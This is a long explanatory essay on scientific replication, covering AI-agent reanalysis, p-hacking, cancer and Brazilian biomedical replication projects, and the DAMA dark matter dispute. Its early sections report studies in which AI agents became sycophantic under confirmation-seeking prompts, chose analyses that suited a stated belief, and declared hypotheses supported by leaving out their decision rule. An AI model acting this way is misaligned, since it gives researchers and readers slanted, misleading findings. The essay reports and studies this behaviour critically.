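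But agreement rates are a poor way to detect this bias, because a model that agrees too readily will score well whenever most of the claims are sound. A better test includes claims that are known to fail. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports results of this kind for Codex on the 221 tasks. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible results from 62% to 74%, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. The prompt had made Codex more agreeable without making it better at the task. The Center for Open Science is building a benchmark that compares AI systems with human teams on reproduction, robustness and replication. It includes replications whose outcomes nobody has yet observed, so the systems can't answer those from memory.

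The 95% is probably due mostly to the narrower task. It is good evidence that a model can follow a paper to the same conclusion, which makes the model useful for screening, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is right.

### Searching for a significant result

Cheap reanalysis also helps people who want a particular answer. Even if no effect exists, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is

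1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

If 100 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Running many analyses and reporting only the one that worked is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink, whose food laboratory at Cornell University repeatedly divided and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of the laboratory's papers, and Wansink resigned.

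Samuel Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions with Claude and Codex AI agents on papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results, calling it misconduct. Less direct requests can work better. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the football dataset, with four models and five sets of instructions. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, as Auspurg and Brüderl would want, but the conclusions still differed. Telling the AI analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. But analysts strongly encouraged to seek confirmation supported the hypothesis far more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. A second AI model audited every run and rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking ones. Excluding the rejected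 runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a belief alone was enough to shift AI agents' results. The agents analysed survey data that human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents received a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and picked one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and then drifted apart. The final gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to people's attitudes, the gap shrank by more than half but didn't disappear.

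The agents didn't need to make obvious mistakes to do this. Analyses that counted the immigrants already living in a country tended to find that immigration reduced support for welfare, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find the opposite. Each group of agents more often used the measure that suited its belief. When two agents saw similar negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent accepted the result, while the pro-immigration agent suspected confounding and adjusted further. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, and a majority of them found no major error in 31 of 40 reports.

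Alizadeh and colleagues also studied immigration and social policy, but in their experiment an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods without shifting their average estimates or their verdicts. The results may differ because Miao's agents had to choose one result from 100, which gave a belief more opportunity to influence the outcome. But when explicitly told to look for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It left out its rule for deciding when the evidence was sufficient, rather than loosening it. A reader would have had to check the estimates, and not only the conclusion, to notice this.

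An analyst can also search for a result before running any statistics, when a language model labels the data, for example by sorting thousands of speeches into hostile and friendly. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, varied the model and the prompt. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for about 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 68% of the hypotheses.

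### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

A preregistered plan commits the analyst to one analysis before the result is known, which restores the 5% false positive rate if the analyst follows the plan. Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With an existing dataset, a dishonest analyst can search first and file the plan afterwards, and one of Miao's agents needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try 100 models. Analysts also depart from their plans. Alizadeh and colleagues found that human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

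Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers who label data with a language model commit in advance to using the next model released. Because that model is not yet available to try, researchers cannot have chosen it for its results.

Preregistration still produces only one analysis, and another team might have planned a different one. A multiverse analysis instead runs many defensible analyses and reports the spread of results. This used to take a lot of work, but Miao and colleagues built one for the immigration question for about $100. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed an AI review, 71% gave a negative estimate, though the typical effect was tiny. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of people did.

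They also propose an m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If the human researchers had picked their analyses at random from this collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among their significant results. Among the agents' significant results it was about 17%, so significance alone doesn't explain the 40%.

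This is consistent with selective reporting, but a low m-value doesn't make an analysis wrong. An expert may use an unusual method because she knows of a confounder the agents overlooked, and thousands of analyses can share the same mistake. Someone must also decide which analyses are defensible, and that decision can be biased. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, so others can see what the agents were asked to find.

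If the dataset is large, a simpler precaution is to withhold half of it from an agent, let the agent search the other half freely, and then test its best result once on the withheld half.

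## Replicating laboratory biology

A reanalysis needs only data and a computer, but to repeat a biology experiment, someone must first get the right cells or mice and then make the procedure work. In 2011 the drug company Bayer reported that it had confirmed only 25% of the promising findings it had tried to repeat, and in 2012 Amgen reported confirming only 11%, mostly in cancer research in both cases. The companies gave few details of what had failed or how they had tested it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the findings or the repeats were at fault.

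The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology (2013–2021) ran the same kind of test in public. Its organisers chose 53 of the most cited and most read papers published from 2010 to 2012 in preclinical cancer research, the work on cells and animals that comes before trials in people. All but three had appeared in the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals. The organisers picked 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions and paid contract laboratories and university facilities to repeat them. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* had to approve each plan before work began.

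### From 193 experiments to 50

The project completed only 50 of the experiments, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) records the stages at which the others stopped.

| Stage | Experiments left |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
| Kept after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Plan submitted to reviewers | 97 |
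| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The first obstacle was missing statistics. To decide how many mice or dishes to use, a team needs the original effect size, which it calculates from the averages, the spread and the sample size. These data were public for 4 of the 193 experiments. On request, the original authors sent raw data for 31 more and summaries for 27, but nothing for the other 131. The team sometimes had to estimate values by measuring the heights of bars in published graphs.

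No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough for someone else to repeat it. In the better cases, the team lacked catalogue numbers or the density of the cells at a certain step. In the worst cases, the paper left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse, or which day they had measured the tumours.

For 136 experiments the team also needed a cell line, antibody, mouse strain or piece of DNA that no supplier or public collection offered. The original authors were willing to share what they had for 94 of them. One group agreed to send a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells, but more than a year later the two institutions still hadn't finished the legal agreement, so the team made its own copy.

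The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply, and some questioned the value of replication. Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful (r = −0.20), so workload explains little of the variation. The team dropped 83 experiments during this stage, including some workable ones it gave up to finish others.

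Cells and animals did not always behave as expected once the experiments began. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, 51 needed changes to the approved protocol, and the laboratories made all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. One study used cancer cells engineered to glow so that researchers could follow the disease in living mice, but the mice fell ill without glowing. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and completed the experiment. In another study, at least 80% of the tumour cells had to take up a certain gene before the main test could start. The team never reached that level, even with new cells and advice from the original authors, and gave up. Because the main test never started, this failure is almost no evidence for or against the original claim.

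A replication took on average 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from choosing the paper to publishing the result, and laboratory work took up 90 of those weeks. The organisers had budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent about $52,600, not counting the cost of their own staff. The total was $1.52 million, or about $30,000 for each of the 50 completed experiments.

### What the completed replications found

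The 50 experiments contained 158 effects, since one experiment might measure both tumour size and survival. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared each with the original. For positive effects reported as numbers, the median effect size fell from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. The 2015 psychology replications had found a drop of about half.

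The team used several of the success criteria that the SCORE project later applied to social science. For null effects, where the original paper reported no difference, a non-significant replication result counts as a success in the first and fifth rows.

| Criterion | Positive effects (97) | Null effects (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 43% | 73% |
| Original effect inside the replication's interval | 18% | 73% |
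| Replication effect inside the original's interval | 43% | 80% |
| Prediction interval | 58% | 80% |
| Meta-analysis | 62% | 67% |
| At least three of these five | 40% | 80% |

If the original effect sizes had been right, about 87% of the positive effects should have been significant again. The better score for null effects is less impressive than it looks, because there were only 15 of them and a small experiment can easily produce "no significant difference" whether or not a difference exists.

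As in social science, small samples help explain the inflated effects. The median positive effect was based on eight observations. With two groups of four, a difference must be at least 1.73 standard deviations to be significant (for samples this small, the multiplier is about 2.45 instead of 1.96).

The replications were also small, with a median sample of 12. With two groups of six, a difference must be about 1.29 standard deviations or more to be statistically significant, so a replication of that size would usually miss a true effect of 0.43. The project is strong evidence that the published effects were much too large, but weaker evidence that any particular effect was zero.

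Animal experiments replicated less often by the significance criterion, at 12% compared with 54% for the rest. But the effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups (84% and 78%). The animal effects were smaller to begin with, so fewer of them were still detectable in the replications. None of the original animal experiments reported blinding, the practice of keeping the person who measures the tumours from knowing which mice got the drug.

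### The dispute over iRGD

One of the replications concerned iRGD, a short chain of amino acids. Sugahara and colleagues (2010) reported in *Coadministration of a Tumor-Penetrating Peptide Enhances the Efficacy of Cancer Drugs* that iRGD made tumours in mice more permeable, so that drugs injected with it got further in. The drugs didn't have to be chemically attached to iRGD, so in principle it could improve many existing treatments.

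The replicators planned to test the peptide with doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, in mice with human prostate tumours. The original paper gave the strain and sex of the mice and the number of cells implanted. It didn't explain how to grow the tumours, gave only a general description of how to make the peptide, and didn't define what counted as a positive area in the stain for dying cells. The replicating laboratory filled these gaps with its own usual methods. Kandela, Chou and Chow published the plan in *Registered report* in May 2015. Seventeen days later they issued a *Correction* (2015) because the plan gave the wrong sequence for the peptide.

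Mantis, Kandela and Aird (2017), in *Replication Study*, found that iRGD didn't increase the amount of doxorubicin that got into the tumours. Tumours in mice given iRGD and doxorubicin weighed about as much as tumours in mice given doxorubicin alone, and the difference wasn't significant. When the team pooled its data on cell death with the original study's, the combined effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.21).

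Erkki Ruoslahti, senior author on the original paper, disputed the verdict. He told *Nature* that at least ten other laboratories had confirmed his group's findings, and that he worried about raising money for clinical development. Luck alone is unlikely to explain ten successes, since at a 5% false positive rate they would take about 200 attempts. However, nobody knows how many laboratories tried, and those that saw no effect had little reason to publish. Both sides could also be right if iRGD works in some tumours but not in this one as this laboratory grew it. One replication in one laboratory can't show which explanation is correct.

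### Three laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative assigned every experiment to three laboratories for replication. Its organisers searched Brazilian papers from 1998 to 2017 for significant results obtained with three common methods (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2026). In the MTT assay, researchers add a yellow dye that living cells turn purple, and the depth of colour indicates how many cells are alive and active. In RT-PCR, they copy a cell's RNA into DNA and multiply the DNA until they can measure it, which shows how active a gene is. The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers consider a rat or mouse less anxious if it spends more time in the open arms.

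The laboratories didn't know the original result or who had obtained it. Each received a protocol with the missing details marked and filled them in independently. The organisers gave them no answers from the original authors, because they wanted to know how often a working laboratory could repeat a finding from the published paper alone. They had planned 180 replications, and 56 laboratories completed 143, covering 56 experiments. The completion rate was much higher than the cancer project's, mainly because the experiments were simpler. The organisers had excluded any they expected to cost more than about $1,300 to repeat.

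A committee that hadn't seen the results then ruled 53 of the 143 replications invalid. In 18 the laboratory had strayed too far from the protocol, and in 9 the sample was too small. Another 6 were poorly documented, 2 couldn't be interpreted, and 6 had several faults. The remaining 12 had used the wrong experimental unit. For example, if a researcher takes three samples from one flask of cells, she has measured one batch three times, and the samples will agree more closely than three separately grown batches would. In replies to reviewers, published by eLife, the organisers also describe a protocol in which someone had changed a concentration from millimolar to micromolar, a thousandfold error that one of the three laboratories missed.

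The 90 valid replications covered 45 experiments, of which between 20% and 44% replicated, depending on the criterion. The lowest figure is the share with a significant combined result in the original direction. The median difference between treated and untreated groups fell from 80% in the original papers to 8% in the replications. An earlier preprint, discussed in eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, counted 97 valid replications of 47 experiments and put the replication rate between 15% and 45%.

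The replications were also much more variable. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was typically almost twice as high as in the original, and nearly four times as high for RT-PCR. Either the replicating laboratories worked less precisely, or the published figures understated the variation. Researchers may have dropped outliers, or treated several samples from one flask as independent. They may also have labelled the standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n) as the standard deviation. With four samples, this mistake makes the data look half as variable as they were.

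We can't tell from the study how much each explanation contributed. But a dozen replications failed validation solely because they used the wrong experimental unit, although the organisers had defined the correct one in the protocol. The original researchers came from the same research community and had no such instructions, so many of them probably made the same mistake.

Greater variability also reduced the replications' power, which the organisers had set at 95%. Among experiments that still had at least 80% power, the success rate was between 26% and 38% on three of the criteria. Low power therefore explains some of the failures, particularly for RT-PCR, but not most of them.

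### Skill and local conditions

Biologists often attribute a failed replication to a lack of tacit skill, the practical knowledge that experimenters have but can't fully write down. There is good evidence that such skill exists. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that no laboratory had succeeded using published information alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one.

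The Brazilian laboratories had similar difficulties. They departed from their own protocols in 95% of replications, most often because the cells or animals didn't behave as expected, and many said they couldn't have foreseen this without having used the model before. The organisers concluded that they should have allowed pilot experiments first. Replications that the committee judged to have departed further from the protocol tended to show more shrinkage, though the correlation was weak (0.27). Laboratories with no stake in the answer often got quite different results from one another.

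Other evidence counts against skill as the main explanation. In the cancer project, success didn't clearly depend on whether the original authors had shared materials or how well they had clarified the method, though the sample was small. In Brazil, the replications that the committee threw out succeeded about as often as the ones it kept. The Brazilian comparison is weaker evidence, because some faults, such as counting one flask three times, make a significant result more likely.

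The original results differed from the replications more than the replications differed from one another, by a median factor of 1.21 overall and 1.55 for the maze. For the MTT assay the factor was only 1.12, which could be chance. If local conditions were the whole explanation, the originals would differ from the replications about as much as the replications differed from one another. Selective publication would produce the larger difference. So would unusually skilled original laboratories, but someone would have to show that they were more skilled.

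Critics also tend to raise the importance of local conditions after they have seen the result. The cancer project tested a finding that drugs called PARP inhibitors kill cells of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team couldn't get all the original cell lines, so it proposed others from the same disease, and Errington and colleagues report that the reviewers raised no objection. When the drugs had no significant effect, reviewers blamed the different cell lines and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was the same as in the original study. The team published these suggestions as possible explanations but refused to change its conclusion. This was reasonable, because although the cell lines may well matter, the way to find out is to test the old and new ones side by side.

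Tacit skill is a good explanation for why so many replications were never finished and for part of the disagreement between laboratories, but it gives little reason to keep believing the published effect size.

### When a result works in only one laboratory

Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in one laboratory's mice but nowhere else. The paper's measurement was correct, but its general claim that the drug shrinks tumours was wrong. The drug works only under some condition that nobody has identified. Other researchers can't build on that, and a company has little reason to expect the drug to work in patients, who differ from one another far more than laboratory mice do.

 

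Conflicting results can still be a useful lead if the laboratories look together for the condition that differs. In 2014 Mina Bissell's group in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston reported that they had spent over a year getting different results from the same kind of breast tissue. They found the cause only when they worked side by side. One group stirred the tissue vigorously to break it up, while the other rocked it gently, and neither had thought its method worth mentioning.

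A result may appear in only one laboratory because of which runs that laboratory discards. Researchers have to throw out some runs, such as those in which the cells died of an infection. But if they decide after seeing the data, they can call each disappointing run a technical failure and keep the one that worked. Neves and Amaral (2020), in *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria*, recommend setting the rules for exclusion in advance. This proved difficult in the Brazilian project, where laboratories set standards, such as for RNA purity, that they then couldn't meet. Having a committee judge each run without seeing its result worked better.

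Researchers can also involve a second laboratory before they publish. In *Want to Boost Reproducibility?*, Daley reports a 2018 modelling study in which spreading an animal experiment over as few as two laboratories raised the chance of finding the true effect size by up to 23 percentage points. Mice in one laboratory share food, handlers and many other conditions, so adding more mice makes the estimate more precise only for that laboratory.

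## The DAMA dark matter signal

Running a physics experiment longer in one place has the same drawback as adding mice in one laboratory. In 1997 the DAMA collaboration, a mostly Italian group of physicists, reported that crystals under an Italian mountain registered slightly more particles in summer than in winter, as expected if the galaxy is full of dark matter. The group kept measuring until 2024, and chance no longer plausibly explains the pattern. But two other teams, which began taking data with the same material in 2016 and 2017, haven't found it.

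### A yearly rise and fall

Dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy. Astronomers know it only by its gravity. One long-favoured candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, which would very occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. If a cloud of WIMPs fills the galaxy, the Sun is moving through it and carrying the Earth along. The Earth also circles the Sun at 30 km per second. In early June the two motions partly add up, so the Earth meets the particles faster, and in early December they partly cancel. A detector's count rate should therefore differ from its average by

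S(t) = S<sub>m</sub> cos[2π(t − t<sub>0</sub>) ÷ T]

where S<sub>m</sub> is the size of the variation, T is one year and t<sub>0</sub> is the date of the peak, about 2 June.

The DAMA team used crystals of sodium iodide, which give off a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in them. Sensors called photomultiplier tubes measure the brightness of the flash, which indicates the deposited energy in kiloelectronvolts (keV). The first experiment, DAMA/NaI, used about 100 kg of crystals and ran from 1995 to 2002. DAMA/LIBRA, with about 250 kg in 25 crystals, followed from 2003 to 2024. Both sat in the Gran Sasso laboratory under 1,400 m of rock. According to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026), the rock stops all but about a millionth of the muons, the penetrating particles that cosmic rays produce.

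The final analysis, *Model-independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2-empowered* (Bernabei, Belli and colleagues, 2026), found a variation of 10.3 ± 0.7 counts per day per tonne per keV between 2 and 6 keV, peaking within a few days of 2 June. The 25 crystals together averaged about 780 counts a day in this energy range, with about 10 more in early June and 10 fewer in early December. The variation appeared only below 6 keV and only when a single crystal flashed, as expected for WIMPs, which would almost never hit two crystals in a row.

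The best-fit period is 0.9975 ± 0.0005 years, nearly five standard errors short of the one-year period that a dark matter signal should have. Bernabei and colleagues still consider the result compatible with dark matter.

### What high significance excludes

Physicists state significance as the number of standard errors, written σ, between a result and zero. They usually require 5σ before they announce a discovery. DAMA's signal had a significance of 6.3σ in 2003. This rose to 9.3σ in *DAMA/LIBRA results and perspectives* (Bernabei, Belli and colleagues, 2016), 12.9σ in *First model independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2* (2018) and 15.3σ in the final analysis. If the rate had varied only by chance, the probability of a 15.3σ result would be about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>.

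That calculation covers only statistical error, the random variation that shrinks as data accumulate. A systematic error is a fault in the apparatus or analysis, or an overlooked influence, that pushes every measurement the same way, and more data don't reduce it. Between the 2016 and 2026 papers, the total exposure (the mass of the crystals times the running time) grew from 1.33 to 3.40 tonne-years, a factor of 2.6. Significance grows with the square root of exposure, so a steady effect at 9.3σ should have reached about 14.9σ, close to what the team found. But an equipment fault that recurred yearly would have grown in significance just as fast as a dark matter signal.

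The possibility of an unnoticed seasonal fault limits how much any single experiment can prove. If one in a hundred experiments of this kind has such a fault of about the right size, a significant yearly signal multiplies the odds in favour of dark matter by at most 100, whether the signal is at 6σ or 15σ.

### Indirect tests with other materials

Liquid xenon detectors are more than ten million times as sensitive to standard WIMPs as DAMA's detectors, and Martinez and colleagues report that the xenon detectors had found no evidence of dark matter. In September 2026 the team behind one of them, LZ, announced an "interesting signal" that might hint at dark matter, according to Antena 3 CNN's *Oamenii de știință spun că au detectat un „semnal interesant”* (2026). That signal wouldn't by itself support DAMA's claim, because a standard WIMP common enough to cause DAMA's signal would have shown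 up in xenon years earlier.

The standard comparison of xenon with sodium iodide depends on assumptions about how fast dark matter particles move, how heavy they are, and whether they interact with protons, with neutrons or with the spin of either. Mass matters because a particle passes on energy most efficiently to a nucleus of similar mass. Xenon nuclei are about as heavy as iodine nuclei but much heavier than sodium nuclei, so a light particle could show up better in sodium.

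A xenon experiment is therefore an indirect test of DAMA's claim. It tests what a theory of the signal predicts for a different material, and if the prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it could be wrong (the Duhem–Quine problem again). A direct replication repeats the measurement in the same material. Whatever dark matter is, if it produces a yearly variation in one set of sodium iodide crystals, it should produce the same variation in another.

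Indirect tests still ruled out many explanations of the signal. In 2007 a Korean team using caesium iodide excluded WIMPs above a certain mass that scatter off iodine, and detectors containing fluorine excluded those that interact with the spin of protons. DAMA's own data later excluded the simplest kind of WIMP. When the team lowered its threshold (the smallest energy it counts) from 2 to 1 keV, the signal from such a WIMP should have risen steeply at the new energies if the particle was light, or fallen if it was heavy, but the observed signal rose gently. Bernabei and colleagues answer that many other models fit, given the uncertainties in astrophysics and nuclear physics. Martinez and colleagues say that the remaining models need fine-tuning. More xenon data can't fully resolve this disagreement. Reindl (2026) noted in a talk that a European consortium of astroparticle physicists had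 called for a test with the same target material as DAMA's.

### Building a second detector

Sodium iodide is fairly cheap and the detectors are easy to run, but the crystals must be extremely pure. Traces of radioactive potassium and lead produce flashes at the same energies as the signal. Random variation in this background, B, limits how precisely anyone can measure a yearly variation:

error in S<sub>m</sub> ≈ √[2B ÷ (exposure × width of energy range)]

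DAMA's background was about 0.8 counts per day per kilogram per keV, according to *The SABRE South Technical Design Report Executive Summary* (2024). The crystals of ANAIS-112, the Spanish replication, averaged 3.2. After six years, ANAIS-112 had an exposure of about 229,000 kilogram-days. Over a range of 5 keV, the formula gives an error of 2.4 counts per day per tonne per keV, about a quarter of DAMA's signal. With a background as low as DAMA's, its error after six years would have been half as large.

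Earlier teams had too little material or too much background. A British group ran about 55 kg of crystals from 2000 to 2003, and in 2010 another team lowered 17 kg into the Antarctic ice. The supplier for ANAIS began making the experiment's detectors in 2012, 15 years after DAMA's first report. ANAIS started in August 2017 with 112.5 kg of crystals in the Canfranc laboratory in the Pyrenees. The other replication, COSINE-100, ran in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023. It had 106 kg of crystals, of which 61 kg worked well enough to use. The crystals sat in 2,200 litres of liquid that also flashes when radiation passes through it, so the team could discard events that coincided with a flash in the liquid.

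To avoid the experimenter's regress, both teams needed to show that they could have detected a signal. They checked their energy scale using radioactive decays inside the crystals, which produce flashes of known energy (0.9 and 3.2 keV). They also added artificial signals of DAMA's size to simulated data, and their analyses recovered those signals. The COSINE team developed its method without seeing when the events in the signal range had occurred, as Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2024) explain in *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA*.

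### What the replications found

The table gives S<sub>m</sub> in counts per day per tonne per keV, with the DAMA values that the two teams used for comparison.

| Experiment | Exposure (kg-years) | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 (1–6 keV); 2,462 (2–6 keV) | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
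| COSINE and ANAIS combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, put the disagreement between ANAIS and DAMA at 4.0σ in the wider energy range and 3.5σ in the narrower one. COSINE's evidence is weaker. Its 2–6 keV result lies about midway between zero and DAMA's value and is compatible with either. COSINE's strongest exclusion, 3.57σ, comes from 1–3 keV, where DAMA's signal is largest.

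The two teams then pooled their results in Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*. They first analysed three years of data from both detectors together, using two statistical methods, and got matching answers. For the full six years, the average of the two teams' results excluded DAMA's signal at 4.7σ for 1–6 keV and 3.5σ for 2–6 keV. Both teams have published their data, and an independent reanalysis of the first three years, *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025), also found no evidence of a yearly cycle.

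The replications aren't fully independent of each other. The same manufacturer grew both sets of crystals from similar powder, so a peculiarity of those crystals would affect both experiments. Their combined result is also still short of 5σ. ANAIS stopped taking data in January 2026, and its full dataset should be able to test DAMA's signal at about 5σ, but *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review from November, gives only the six-year result.

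### Ordinary explanations

If dark matter isn't responsible, something else made DAMA's count rate vary for more than two decades. Physicists have suggested seasonal changes in muons, neutrons, radon and temperature, as well as helium leaking into the photomultiplier tubes. The DAMA team's best argument against such causes is that background radiation of this kind would also produce events at higher energies. If it varied enough to explain the signal, the count rate above 90 keV should vary by tens of counts per day per kilogram, but the team measured a variation of −0.01 ± 0.07.

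Martinez and colleagues, who belong to the two rival collaborations, agree that none of the proposed causes is likely to reproduce the size and timing of the signal year after year. However, the DAMA team has not released its data, so nobody else can look for a cause it missed.

Another suggestion is that the analysis itself created the signal. For each cycle of roughly a year, the DAMA team subtracted that cycle's average rate and looked for a pattern in what was left. If the background slowly rises, this leaves a sawtooth, which is below average at the start of each cycle and above average at the end. The cosine that best fits a year-long sawtooth peaks three quarters of the way through, which is early June for a cycle that starts in early September. Its amplitude is the yearly rise divided by π. A background of 0.8 that rose by only 4% a year could therefore produce a false signal as large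 as DAMA's.

Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*. When they analysed COSINE's data with DAMA's method, they found a significant yearly variation, but it peaked at almost the opposite time of year. COSINE's background was falling as radioactive contamination decayed, which turns the sawtooth upside down. In simulations of DAMA without dark matter, a similar background gave a variation about as large as DAMA's, but again with the opposite timing. The method can create a false signal, but to produce DAMA's, the background would have had to rise for years, and nobody has a good physical reason why it should.

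Bernabei and colleagues also reanalysed their last three cycles using one constant background for all three instead of a separate one for each. If a steady rise in the background were producing a false signal, this change wouldn't remove it completely, but would cut it roughly in half for cycles with these dates. The variation instead came out slightly larger. This is good evidence against the sawtooth explanation, at least for those three years, although a fit that allowed the background to change steadily would have tested it more directly.

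### How much light a recoil gives

DAMA's main objection to the replications is that the detectors may not be comparable. When a particle hits a nucleus, the recoiling nucleus produces much less light than an electron with the same energy. The ratio of the two amounts of light is the quenching factor. Physicists calibrate their detectors with radiation that hits electrons, so a sodium nucleus recoiling with 20 keV registers as 6 keV if the quenching factor is 0.3 and as 4 keV if it is 0.2.

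In 1996 the DAMA team measured a quenching factor of 0.3 for sodium in its crystals. The ANAIS team found about 0.21 in crystals like its own, and the COSINE team found about 0.13 at a recoil energy of 10 keV. If the crystals really differ this much, the three detectors record different collisions at 2–6 keV. The sodium recoils that DAMA sees in that range would appear at about 1.3–4 keV in ANAIS and 0.85–3.1 keV in COSINE.

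Both teams repeated their analyses in these shifted ranges. ANAIS still disagreed with DAMA at 4.2σ, and COSINE disagreed at about 3.2σ, or 2.8σ if the particles hit iodine. So a simple difference in quenching doesn't explain the disagreement. If dark matter hits electrons instead of nuclei, the quenching factor doesn't matter.

Under this assumption, a sodium recoil that registers as 1 keV in DAMA would register as about 0.7 keV in ANAIS, below its 1 keV analysis threshold. ANAIS therefore can't check a small range of energies at the bottom of DAMA's signal, and DAMA's final run widened this gap by going down to 0.5 keV. But much of the signal lies at energies that ANAIS can measure.

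Bernabei and colleagues reply that the detectors also differ in shielding, electronics and analysis, and they call the joint result "intrinsically uncertain". Every replication differs from the original in some way, but the objection holds only if a difference could hide the signal. Amaré and colleagues calculated that ANAIS's efficiency at detecting events would have to fluctuate by at least 5% to have a realistic chance of hiding a signal as large as DAMA's. The measured fluctuation was 0.3%. Several smaller differences might together hide the signal. *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter* (2025) examines this possibility under a range of assumptions and calls it a "contrived cancellation" in its subtitle. Dark matter is now an unlikely explanation for DAMA's signal, even though nobody has found the real explanation.

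More replications are coming. SABRE plans one detector at Gran Sasso and another in Australia, where the seasons are reversed but a dark matter signal would still peak in June. COSINUS, also at Gran Sasso, will measure the heat from each collision as well as the light, which largely avoids the quenching problem in its own crystals. Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics still has DAMA's crystals, and Martinez and colleagues urge physicists to measure the crystals' quenching factor directly. But the DAMA team dismantled the rest of the apparatus in autumn 2024, so if the fault lay in how the parts worked together, the unreleased data may be the only way to find it.

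## Hormone therapy and minimum wages

Even with more than two decades of data, DAMA's researchers couldn't show that dark matter caused their signal, because collecting more data doesn't remove a fault in the method. Studies of people have the same limit. Researchers have followed tens of thousands of women to learn whether hormone therapy after menopause prevents heart disease, and economists have examined well over a hundred minimum wage increases to learn whether they reduce employment. In both cases experts kept disagreeing, mostly about which groups can fairly be compared.

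### Lower risk among nurses, higher risk in a trial

At menopause, usually around age 50, a woman's ovaries stop producing most of their oestrogen. Hormone therapy replaces it, which relieves hot flushes and protects bone. Women who still have a womb usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb's lining. Because heart disease becomes more common after menopause, many doctors thought hormone therapy would also prevent it. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

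Much of the evidence came from observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to do instead of assigning them a treatment. For the Nurses' Health Study, 121,700 American nurses filled in a questionnaire in 1976 and received a new one every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, analysed data from 70,533 of these nurses who had passed the menopause. After adjustment for age, current hormone users had 46% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than women who had never used hormones. The users were also leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for these and other risk factors reduced the difference to 39% (relative risk 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71), and also adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise reduced it to 36%.

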